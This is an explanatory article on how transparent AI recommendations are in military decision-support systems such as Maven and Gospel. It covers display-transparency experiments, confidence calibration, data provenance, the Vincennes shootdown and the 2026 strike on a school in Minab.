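# Transparency of AI Recommendations in Military Decision Support

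## What decision-support systems do and what transparency means

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. It may list possible targets, rank incoming threats or propose a course of action, the military term for a plan a commander can choose from several options. Transparency is the degree to which people can trace and review how such a system works and why it made a particular recommendation. It matters because the person who approves a strike is accountable for it and needs to be able to find out what the recommendation is based on.

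Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, before the present interest in artificial intelligence (AI), as Wood, Robbins and colleagues recount in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and the early ones relied on intricate decision trees. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2024, compares them with everyday civilian software, such as navigation apps that propose a route and shopping sites that suggest a product. In principle a person could do the work of these systems by hand, but it would be slow and very tedious.

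### What goes in and what comes out

Some inputs describe the outside world: satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls, phone locations and biometric records. Others come from the armed force itself, such as the locations of its aircraft, the effects of its weapons, its rules of engagement and the goal the user has set. The software combines these into output a person can read in the time available.

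In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the outputs by function into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. A single system may produce all three. A label identifying a vehicle in a video feed as an armoured fighting vehicle is descriptive. A forecast of where a convoy is heading, based on its size, direction and speed, is predictive. A proposal to hit a particular target with a particular weapon is prescriptive.

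Even a descriptive label is an inference. Software that uses machine learning derives its rules from examples, so it marks an object as a missile because the object resembles things labelled "missile" in its training data. Outputs also often combine several functions. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports, with 85 per cent confidence, that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and then recommends a strike with long-range artillery. This message contains four claims: that the vehicle is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy, that it poses a threat, and that artillery is the best response. A reader cannot tell which of them the 85 per cent covers. If each of the first three claims had an 85 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 per cent. Whether artillery is the best response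 depends on what the designers programmed the software to prioritise, which might be speed, economy of ammunition or low risk to civilians.

### Maven and Gospel

Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, is one of two systems that come up often in the public debate. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Department of Defense set up in 2017 so that computer-vision software could do the first pass through drone video that analysts had until then watched by eye. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the present system to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" that fuses sensor data, satellite imagery and information about troops on both sides. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision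 models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each. The user can then select one, see which strike assets are nearby and compare them, for instance by time to strike. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang report in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that blue boxes mark no-strike zones. The same screen therefore provides both description (the box) and the basis for a prescription (the comparison of weapons).

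Maven is now in wide operational use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, but that figure does not show how many of the targets the software had found or ranked. NATO bought its own version in March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025), which reached full operating capability on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026).

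Gospel is an Israeli system that reportedly marks structures as possible targets. A companion system, Lavender, reportedly scores individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. There are conflicting accounts of how soldiers use Gospel. The Israeli military says that intelligence researchers receive its suggestions and that operational and legal teams then examine them. Anonymous insiders told the Israeli magazine +972 that staff worked through a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Nadibaidze and colleagues collected both accounts but could verify neither, and they warn against firm statements about which techniques these systems contain or at what step they were used. This secrecy limits transparency because people outside the armed forces have to judge the systems from official statements,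 leaks and sales demonstrations.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, whereas a decision-support system only produces an output for a person to act on or reject. As Blanchard and Bruun point out, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. That person is therefore the safeguard, and a rather weak one if they have no way to tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

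Decision support also covers more of the targeting process than autonomous weapons do. Autonomous weapons operate at the moment of attack, whereas decision support can also be used earlier, when staff draw up target lists and match weapons to them, and later, when they assess the damage. At the moment of attack, the same equipment can be either one. The US Patriot air-defence system is decision support in its manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and an autonomous weapon in its automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Software can make the two even more alike. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from talks with the company that parts of the platform behind Maven can run so that a person approves a target and the system makes the whole connection from sensor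 to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. A person still decides, but how meaningful that decision is depends on what the soldier could see and check before approving the target.

The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object to this omission in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. They argue that officials have too readily assumed such software leaves human judgement intact, when it has already shaped the choice before a person considers it.

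Wood and colleagues think the word "AI" does more harm than good in this debate because it covers systems with quite different faults. A face-recognition service such as Clearview AI may produce false matches, and more of them for some ethnic groups. Software from the company Primer, which translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A system that nominates targets tempts people to hand over life-and-death decisions, while for many autonomous weapons the main worry is whether they work reliably. Because a criticism of one system may not apply to another, Wood and colleagues want everyone to name the system they mean.

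By that rule, the question of transparent recommendations applies to systems that nominate targets, rank threats or propose courses of action, but not to software that schedules aircraft maintenance. Intelligence software is harder to exclude. A mapping tool recommends nothing, but the ICRC points out that if it puts a civilian building in the wrong place, it can distort every later step of analysis and planning for that area.

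### Transparency and its neighbours

Writers on the subject use several terms almost interchangeably, but the distinctions between them are useful. Explainability is the ability to give an accurate and understandable account of why a system produced a result. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the data, model version, settings and human decisions behind it. Predictability is the ability to foresee what the system will do, including in new situations.

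A tool's calculations can be easy to understand even when its results are not traceable. The ICRC mentions a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Suppose the tool multiplies the speed by the fuel on board and divides by the fuel burned per hour. For an aircraft that flies at 800 kilometres an hour, carries 4,000 kilograms of fuel and burns 2,000 an hour, the answer is 1,600 kilometres. Anyone can redo this calculation, so the tool is interpretable, predictable and easy to explain. Now suppose the fuel figure came from an old report, the aircraft is really carrying 3,000 kilograms, and the tool does not record where its figures come from. The true range is 1,200 kilometres. The pilot can follow every step of the calculation but cannot find the error, because the result is not traceable.

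The formula could be replaced with a neural network that has learned from thousands of past flights and accounts for wind and load. The network may well be more accurate, and if the software logs every input with its source and date, the result becomes traceable. But no one can follow the calculation through the network's many thousands of numerical weights, so the model is no longer interpretable. A separate method might supply a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced afterward, and report that headwind counted most. That explanation may lack faithfulness, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the figure.

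Machine learning systems are hard to predict because a slight change in the input may change the output, and nobody can say beforehand which changes will do so. Many trained networks still give the same output every time for exactly the same input. The ICRC report therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it says that rule-based software always returns the same output for the same input, while machine learning may return different outputs for the same or similar inputs.

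### During the decision and after it

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, divides transparency into display transparency and explainability. Display transparency is a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, which forms part of the operator's grasp of the situation. Explainability is backward-looking information about the logic, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation. For example, display transparency lets an air-defence operator see that the system is tracking two objects, one of them with low confidence. If the crew learns in the debriefing why the system ranked one object above the other, that is an explanation.

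The committee thought that in fast-moving operations people will decide mainly from the display, and that explanations will help them later by correcting their mental model of how the system behaves. When there is time to read, both the display and the explanation can inform the decision directly. Calling explanations "backward-looking" is slightly misleading here, because they look back on what the system did, while the human decision may still be ahead. A planner with an hour to spare, for example, can study the reasons for a recommended course of action before anyone acts on it.

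Not everyone agrees that the display should carry so much information. The argument for it is that a learning system changes, so what operators learned in training goes out of date and they need current information. The committee also reports the opposing argument, that people under fire have no attention to spare for judging a machine, so armed forces must provide transparency beforehand, in training and planning, or afterwards, in review. The committee left this question to further research. The answer probably differs between a missile defence crew with seconds to act and a staff that spends weeks on a target list.

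The division is useful but covers only part of the field. The committee deliberately limited itself to what the person working with the system needs. It left out the transparency of data, algorithms and organisations, some of which a lawyer or an investigator needs.

### The layers of a recommendation

For a fuller account, the table divides a recommendation into five layers, using a plausible near-future system sketched by Rosen and Anderson-Samways as its example. The system combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians, then gives analysts a ranked list of targets. Each target comes with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilian surroundings. The sketch doesn't specify the system's assumptions, so the table's entries for those are illustrative.

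| Layer | What it consists of | In the ranked target list |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The information that enters the system, with its provenance: its recorded origin, date and processing history | Calls, satellite images and posts, and when each dates from |
| Assumptions | The proxies, weights, thresholds and expectations that turn data into a recommendation | How much a post counts against an intercepted call; what score puts a site on the list |
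| Model | The calculation that leads from inputs to output | The steps that combine the evidence into a score |
| Output | The recommendation, with its confidence, alternatives and displayed reasons | The list as the analyst sees it |
| Record | The log of data, model version, settings and human decisions | What the list showed at the time, and who approved what |

The most important distinction is between a system's output and the assumptions and model that produce it. The analyst in this example has high output transparency, because the list is legible and shows both confidence and sources. The analyst lacks transparency of assumptions, which would reveal that, say, vehicles under camouflage netting count as military by default. Transparency of the model is also missing, so no one can check how three weak pieces of evidence produced one strong score. The aircraft tool has the same gap on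 a smaller scale. "Range: 1,600 kilometres" is clear, but it omits the assumption that the aircraft meets no headwind and needs no fuel reserve. The reverse can also happen, as when an engineer can read every line of a program whose users see only an unexplained score.

Machine learning widens this gap, according to the ICRC. In older software, people wrote the assumptions as rules, which a reader could in principle find. A learning system can form its own assumptions from the training data, and these are harder to show to the user or test when the system is more complex. Complex systems also combine steps that used to be taken by different people, each of whom had a chance to object. The user who receives the combined result may be able to decide only whether to rely on the system at all.

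### Who needs which layer

Few people need every layer, and the time they have varies greatly. The operator works from the output but also needs some of the data layer, especially the age and source of the information, and a warning when the current case is unlike those the system was built and tested for. The model's mathematics would be of little use to the operator at that point.

A commander has to know what the system was optimizing for. In the sketch by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the target prepares to move and the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system offers one, reports that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander must now use this information to weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to people nearby. If the system had returned only the highest-scoring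 option, the weights in the score would have determined that trade-off, and the commander might never have known there was a choice.

The legal adviser applies international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, to judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements and that a single system's output is unlikely to be a sufficient basis for them. The assumptions behind an output matter more to the adviser than its display. For example, traditional tools for estimating civilian harm may not count passing people or vehicles, and an adviser who sees only a low estimate cannot know that it excludes those on the road beside the target.

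Engineers need the model and its training data to find out why a system fails and whether a repair has worked. They also need the record, because a fault that nobody can reproduce is very hard to fix. Investigators depend on the record most, because they arrive last, perhaps months after a strike. By then the maps may have changed and the developers may have retrained the model. If nobody kept the old version and its inputs, investigators can only run the new system on new data, which won't show what the original system recommended.

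## What the screen tells the user about a recommendation

Psychologists can fairly easily test output transparency, the visibility of the recommendation itself. They show people recommendations with different amounts of accompanying information and count how often people decide correctly.

### Three levels of information

Much of this research uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, based it on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned each step into a requirement for the display. Level 1 shows the software's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 gives its reasoning, including the constraints it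 took into account. Level 3 gives the expected outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty.

Suppose an unidentified boat approaches a naval base at night, and the software recommends which of two unmanned vessels to send. The table shows what an officer might read at each level.

| Level | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| 1. State and plan | Send Vessel 2 to the north pier by the eastern channel. Vessel 2 is now at the fuel dock. |
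| 2. Reasoning | Vessel 1 is closer but has no infrared camera, and it is dark. |
| 3. Projection and uncertainty | Vessel 2 arrives in 6 to 9 minutes. The boat reaches the pier in about 10. Fog may slow Vessel 2. |

If the screen shows only the plan, the officer sees that the software has passed over the nearer vessel and may think this is a mistake. The reasoning explains the choice and gives the officer a claim to check, that Vessel 1 has no camera, which would be wrong if a crew had fitted one that morning. The projection shows that the margin could be as little as a minute, which might be a reason to send a patrol boat too.

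A display can convey much of this without text. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which the vehicles that can arrive soonest have the largest icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. They also don't think every user needs every level. An officer with only a few seconds may manage with the plan and its expected outcome, without the reasoning.

The display is meant to get people to accept correct recommendations (correct use) and reject wrong ones (correct rejection), not to increase their trust. If the software is unreliable, Chen and colleagues expect a good display to lower people's trust in it.

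### What the experiments found

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on college students who played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three settings: the plan alone, the plan with reasoning, and the plan with reasoning, projection and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

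Adding the reasoning raised correct use by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent, according to figures the National Academies committee quotes. Adding projection and uncertainty raised correct rejection by another 14 per cent, but correct use by only 2, so this information mainly helped people catch mistakes. Neither workload nor response time went up.

These gains are encouraging but rest on few cases. Each person saw only three wrong plans per setting, so the 14 per cent, if it means percentage points, is less than half a plan per person. The mistakes also suited this sort of display, because participants could find them by comparing the reasons on the screen with information from elsewhere. The experiment did not test whether people notice an error in the data behind the plan.

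*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) brings together related studies, which gave more mixed results. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen. The fullest display again led to the best decisions, but this time people took longer to make them. When Helldin and colleagues showed participants how accurate and uncertain a target classifier's sensors were, the participants classified more targets correctly and trusted the system more, but they were slower and had a heavier workload.

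In another of these studies, by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report, such as "1 hour". People who saw the reason without its age were less complacent and chose better routes. Those who also saw the age did about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet they reported more trust than the group that did best. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret, since the fog may have lifted or thickened. Operators need to know how old their information is, so a designer should probably make the age easier to interpret rather than leave it out.

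Overall, the evidence favours more informative displays. In a 2022 textbook, Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies and found good support for the idea that transparency helps with a well-known problem, in which people supervising automation lose track of what it is doing and then struggle to step in. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports a similar trend across 17 experiments, nine of them military. The two reviews may well share some experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than 32 separate studies would provide.

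Only two of the 17 experiments recorded a higher workload, and the researchers in one of them attributed it to the extra text. Results on trust vary more. Several studies found that people trusted a system more when it displayed its uncertainty, while others found no such effect. By Chen and colleagues' standard, either result could be good or bad, depending on whether the system deserved the trust.

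In a larger experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Seeing the reasoning behind the advice and the projected effects made their decisions faster and more accurate, and they found the work less demanding. But the article also cites earlier experiments in which such information made people more likely to agree with the advice in general. Most of the improvement in those experiments came from accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice, and in one of them people caught less of the bad advice than before. A fuller display can therefore increase automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its quality warrants.

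In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the extra information with and without a recommendation. They expected it to help most when people had to choose without advice. Participants did seem to study it more closely in that case, but it improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. People may find it easier to use such details to check a recommendation than to make a decision on their own.

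Most of these participants were students or other lay people, as they were in 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. Soldiers may behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found that 236 cadets at the US Military Academy were better than comparable members of the public at judging when to rely on an algorithm. But their experiment compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human analyst and did not vary the display.

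### Whether the confidence figure is right

Many displays show a confidence figure next to the recommendation. The figure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of cases in which the system is right. For example, about nine in ten of the detections that a well-calibrated system marks "90%" are correct.

A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the detections into groups with similar stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

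ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

N is the total number of detections, nᵢ is the number in group i, aᵢ is the share of that group that is correct, and cᵢ is the group's average stated confidence. Zero is a perfect score. If 100 detections are all stated at 90 per cent confidence and 25 are correct, they form a single group and the error is (100/100) × |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65. An operator who trusted the stated confidence would expect 10 false detections and get 75.

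A US Air Force test had a similar result. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article listed in the 13 December news round-up of Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. When the testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above, accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", Simpson said, while the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

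Simpson was giving round numbers in a talk, and his wording is ambiguous. The program may have stated an average confidence of about 90 per cent, which would give the error of 0.65, or it may have been confident in about 90 per cent of cases, which would not be enough information to calculate an error. Either way, the program was badly overconfident, and an operator could not have told from the confidence figure that the viewing angle had changed. Evaluators measure calibration on particular test data, and a good result may not hold for a different sensor, season or enemy.

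A well-calibrated confidence figure can still be uninformative. Software that is right 60 per cent of the time and puts "60%" on every detection has a calibration error of zero, but the figure does not help the user tell correct detections from incorrect ones.

Something similar may explain a disappointing result in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). Participants steered a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance aid, and half of them saw how confident the aid was. That half followed its advice on turns about as often as the others, 75 per cent of the time against 72, and steered no more safely. On the hardest problems, the aid stated 65 to 69 per cent confidence and was right about 58 per cent of the time. On the easiest, it stated 75 to 80 per cent and was always right. Taking the middle of each range as the stated confidence gives an expected calibration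 error of about 0.10, far better than in the Air Force case. But stated confidence rose by at most 15 points from the hardest problems to the easiest, while accuracy rose by 42, so the display greatly understated the difference between easy and hard cases.

The 2024 experiment with 131 students showed another reason why people may not benefit from the confidence figure. The software marked its advice as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When participants saw the lower label, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, so the labels brought no overall benefit.

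How the screen displays a probability also affects how users judge it. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, although the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities, and advise designers to state the chance of success rather than of failure, because people take more risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. The advice on wording is debatable, because an 80 per cent chance of success is the same as a 20 per cent chance of failure, and a designer who picks one wording influences the commander's choice.

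### Iran Air Flight 655

A crew can make a wrong decision even when the ship's screens show correct information. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner as it climbed and picked up its civilian transponder signal. But crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, and the crew treated it as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

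One explanation is human error. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgement. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that distrust of a machine can do as much harm as overreliance. Their account probably credits Aegis with too much, since the system supplied the height and transponder signal, and people had to work out what the aircraft was.

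The other explanation concerns the interface. The ship's large shared displays did not show altitude, so to find out whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times from a small console. In terms of the three levels, the crew had the raw fact but had to work out its meaning themselves, during a gun battle with Iranian boats and with only minutes to decide.

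These explanations lead to different remedies. If the crew took in the correct data but disbelieved them, better training might have saved the airliner. If they misread the system and never grasped that the aircraft was climbing, showing the word "climbing" beside the track might have helped more. Both explanations could be partly true, since stress makes it harder for people to compare changing numbers and easier to see what they expect.

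### Before, during or after the operation

The National Academies committee left open whether operators can absorb information about a system while using it, or only in training beforehand and in reviews afterwards. The Vincennes case is relevant because the crew had very little time to study a display.

Some of the experiments support showing users information about a recommendation during the operation. Participants in Mercado's study were no slower with the fullest display, and the 131 students in the 2024 experiment, who had at most 25 seconds per mission, were faster. RoboLeader's short reasons helped people who were doing several tasks at once. However, Stowers and Helldin both found slower decisions, and all of these experiments took place in laboratories, where no participants were under fire.

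Pharmer and colleagues offer some evidence that explaining an aid beforehand helps users judge its advice. In another of their experiments, they told 72 students before the task that the aid took the rules for avoiding collisions into account. The students then followed 61 per cent of its correct advice to turn left, a move that broke those rules, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study. They also followed less of its wrong advice, 68 per cent compared with 85. These differences may not be due to the explanation alone, because the researchers had changed the aid's algorithm as well as the instructions.

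Much of the disagreement goes away once the kind of information is specified. Operators can learn in training which factors a system weighs and when it tends to fail, because these stay the same from case to case, at least until an update. Only a live display can show that Vessel 1 lacks a camera tonight or that the fog report is an hour old. Training can still prepare operators to interpret such entries, which might have helped RoboLeader's users. A full account of the reasoning can usually wait for the review.

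Armed forces can also give themselves more time. The ICRC notes that militaries already recognise "tactical patience", deliberately slowing the pace, as a way to reduce civilian casualties, and it wants decision-support systems to leave time for deliberation. A staff planning a strike on a building can slow down much more easily than a ship's crew who believe an aircraft is attacking them.

### What a good display cannot reveal

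Even if the officer at the naval base had all three levels on the screen, clearly worded, and had time to read them, the screen would not show whether the estimate of 6 to 9 minutes relied on an outdated fog report. It also would not show the weights and thresholds that led the system to recommend Vessel 2.

A display also leaves out whatever the software failed to find or consider. If no sensor picked up a second boat, the map does not show that anything is missing. If the designers gave the software only vessels to choose from, the officer may compare Vessel 1 and Vessel 2 carefully and still miss that the best response was to close the harbour.

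A display also cannot reliably warn users when a task is beyond what the software can handle. The National Academies committee wants displays that help people see when a system is near its limits, but it recognises that some systems cannot detect those limits themselves, as was apparently the case with the Air Force program. An enemy can exploit this weakness, and the ICRC warns in its report that deliberate manipulation of the inputs can produce errors that operators often cannot notice.

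For this reason the ICRC recommends that users be able to check an output against another source. For example, the officer could radio the pier and ask about the fog, but a second screen would add little if it drew on the same forecast.

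## Tracing a recommendation back to its data

An officer at a naval base who checks fog forecasts on two screens must know where each forecast comes from to tell whether they are independent. The recorded history of a piece of data is called its provenance. Without it, nobody can tell whether a recommendation draws on last week's evidence or a ten-year-old file, because the recommendation can look identical on the screen in either case.

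### From the source to the recommendation

A building's place on a list of proposed targets starts with a source, perhaps a satellite image or an informant. An image can show a wall and a guard post but not who works inside. An informant may know that, but may also have a reason to lie.

The collection date comes next, and it is easy to get wrong because a database entry can have several dates. The satellite took the picture, an analyst interpreted it, someone typed the result into a database, and someone else last reviewed the entry, all on different days. Only the date of the picture shows how old the information is. If the screen gives the date of the last review instead, the entry for a building that nobody has looked at since 2013 can appear up to date.

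Processing turns the raw material into something a program can use. An analyst may write "probably a barracks, judging by the wall and guard post", but if the database has only one field for the type of building, the entry becomes "barracks" and the doubt is lost. Even when the doubt is recorded, people may not act on it. The New York Times found an example in the US military's confidential files on civilian casualties. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, US forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into what they took for an Islamic State fighting position, and they struck the building. A military review found that the object was a child, who died in the strike.

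Fusion then combines the entry with data from other sources. Another program compares the result with its criteria and puts the building on the list. The planner may see only a name, a category and a score. The planner can trace the score back to the picture and its date only if every step has kept a link to the step before, because it is impossible to trace past a missing link.

### How fusion can hide an old or weak source

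Suppose a program estimates whether a building is a barracks. It starts from a chance of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and has three pieces of evidence: an image from last week that shows trucks outside, a phone call intercepted three days ago, and a ten-year-old database entry that reads "barracks". For each piece the program has a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the evidence would be if the building were a barracks than if it were not. Say the ratios are 2 for the image, 3 for the call and 6 for the database entry. If the three are independent, the program multiplies them:

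1/4 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90 per cent. The screen might accurately read "Barracks, 90%, three sources, latest three days old" without showing that the oldest item contributes the most. Without that item, the odds are 1/4 × 2 × 3 = 1.5, a probability of 60 per cent.

The evidence may be even weaker than that. Perhaps the callers never mentioned soldiers, and a linguist marked the call as military only because the database listed the address as a barracks. In that case, the program counted the old database entry twice, and there are only two independent sources instead of three. If that entry is wrong, only the trucks remain, a weak source that gives odds of 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, or 33 per cent.

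Fusion software can guard against this by giving old evidence less weight and by recording which items derive from which others. Both safeguards need correct provenance. Checking by hand soon becomes impractical with as many sources as Maven uses.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reports that the school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. President Trump first blamed Iran, without evidence, and later said he would accept the results of the US inquiry. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America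 of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

The best-documented death toll is 157. According to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the conflict research group spent months identifying victims from public sources. It named 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168, with 95 to 111 people injured. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though the two counts may share sources. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, and Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives at least 175.

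Satellite images show how the target record went out of date. CNN described them in July, and 袁 (2026) summarised its report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. The school and the base shared one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025 people were clearly visible playing in the schoolyard. The US military's records still listed the site as a military facility.

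An analyst had flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation retold in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool wasn't connected to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database's core, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule.

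The age of the data may not be the whole problem. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If CNN is right that the fence was there by 2016, the imagery already showed it, and someone misread it or did not compare it with an earlier picture.

CNN's sources also described a failure that better links between databases would not have prevented. They said both MIDB and MARS contained clear notices that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it, and that senior commanders disregarded the notices out of expediency. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts began with the missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most endangered US forces, and many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, were not updated.

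These accounts are compatible, since a commander could have known that the record was old without knowing that the building was a school. But they call for different remedies. Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database would have supplied the missing fact. In CNN's account, the commanders already knew enough about the record's provenance to be suspicious, but lacked the time or the will to act.

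Later checks could have caught the error. Reviewers normally look over a planned target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence's accuracy, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone did. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

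### What part AI played

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed humans. They said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. At that time, they said, the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

Later reporting attributed a larger role to software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not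 assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

On this evidence AI did not cause the error, because the wrong label was in the records before Maven used it. But Maven seems to have passed the error on as a recommendation, so the headline on Albergotti's article goes too far in clearing the software. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have found the school. That holds only for software that searches beyond the military's own records, and by Bloomberg's account Maven used the label without checking it.

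Whether Maven made the strike more likely is still unclear. Its speed may have mattered, since it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But that average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams work at once and planners prepare fixed targets long beforehand. Dated drafts of the target list would be better evidence. If planners had scheduled the site for the first day before Maven recommended it, the recommendation probably made little difference.

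Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, but it cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. A warning in Maven could therefore, like the 2019 note, be visible in one tool but missing from the database that other tools rely on.

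### What remains disputed

*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) recounts that the UN mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base hit the school by accident, and concluded that the United States intentionally targeted the building. This does not contradict the reports of an outdated record, because planners who took the school for part of the base would have aimed at it on purpose. What the planners knew, or should have known, about the building remains in dispute.

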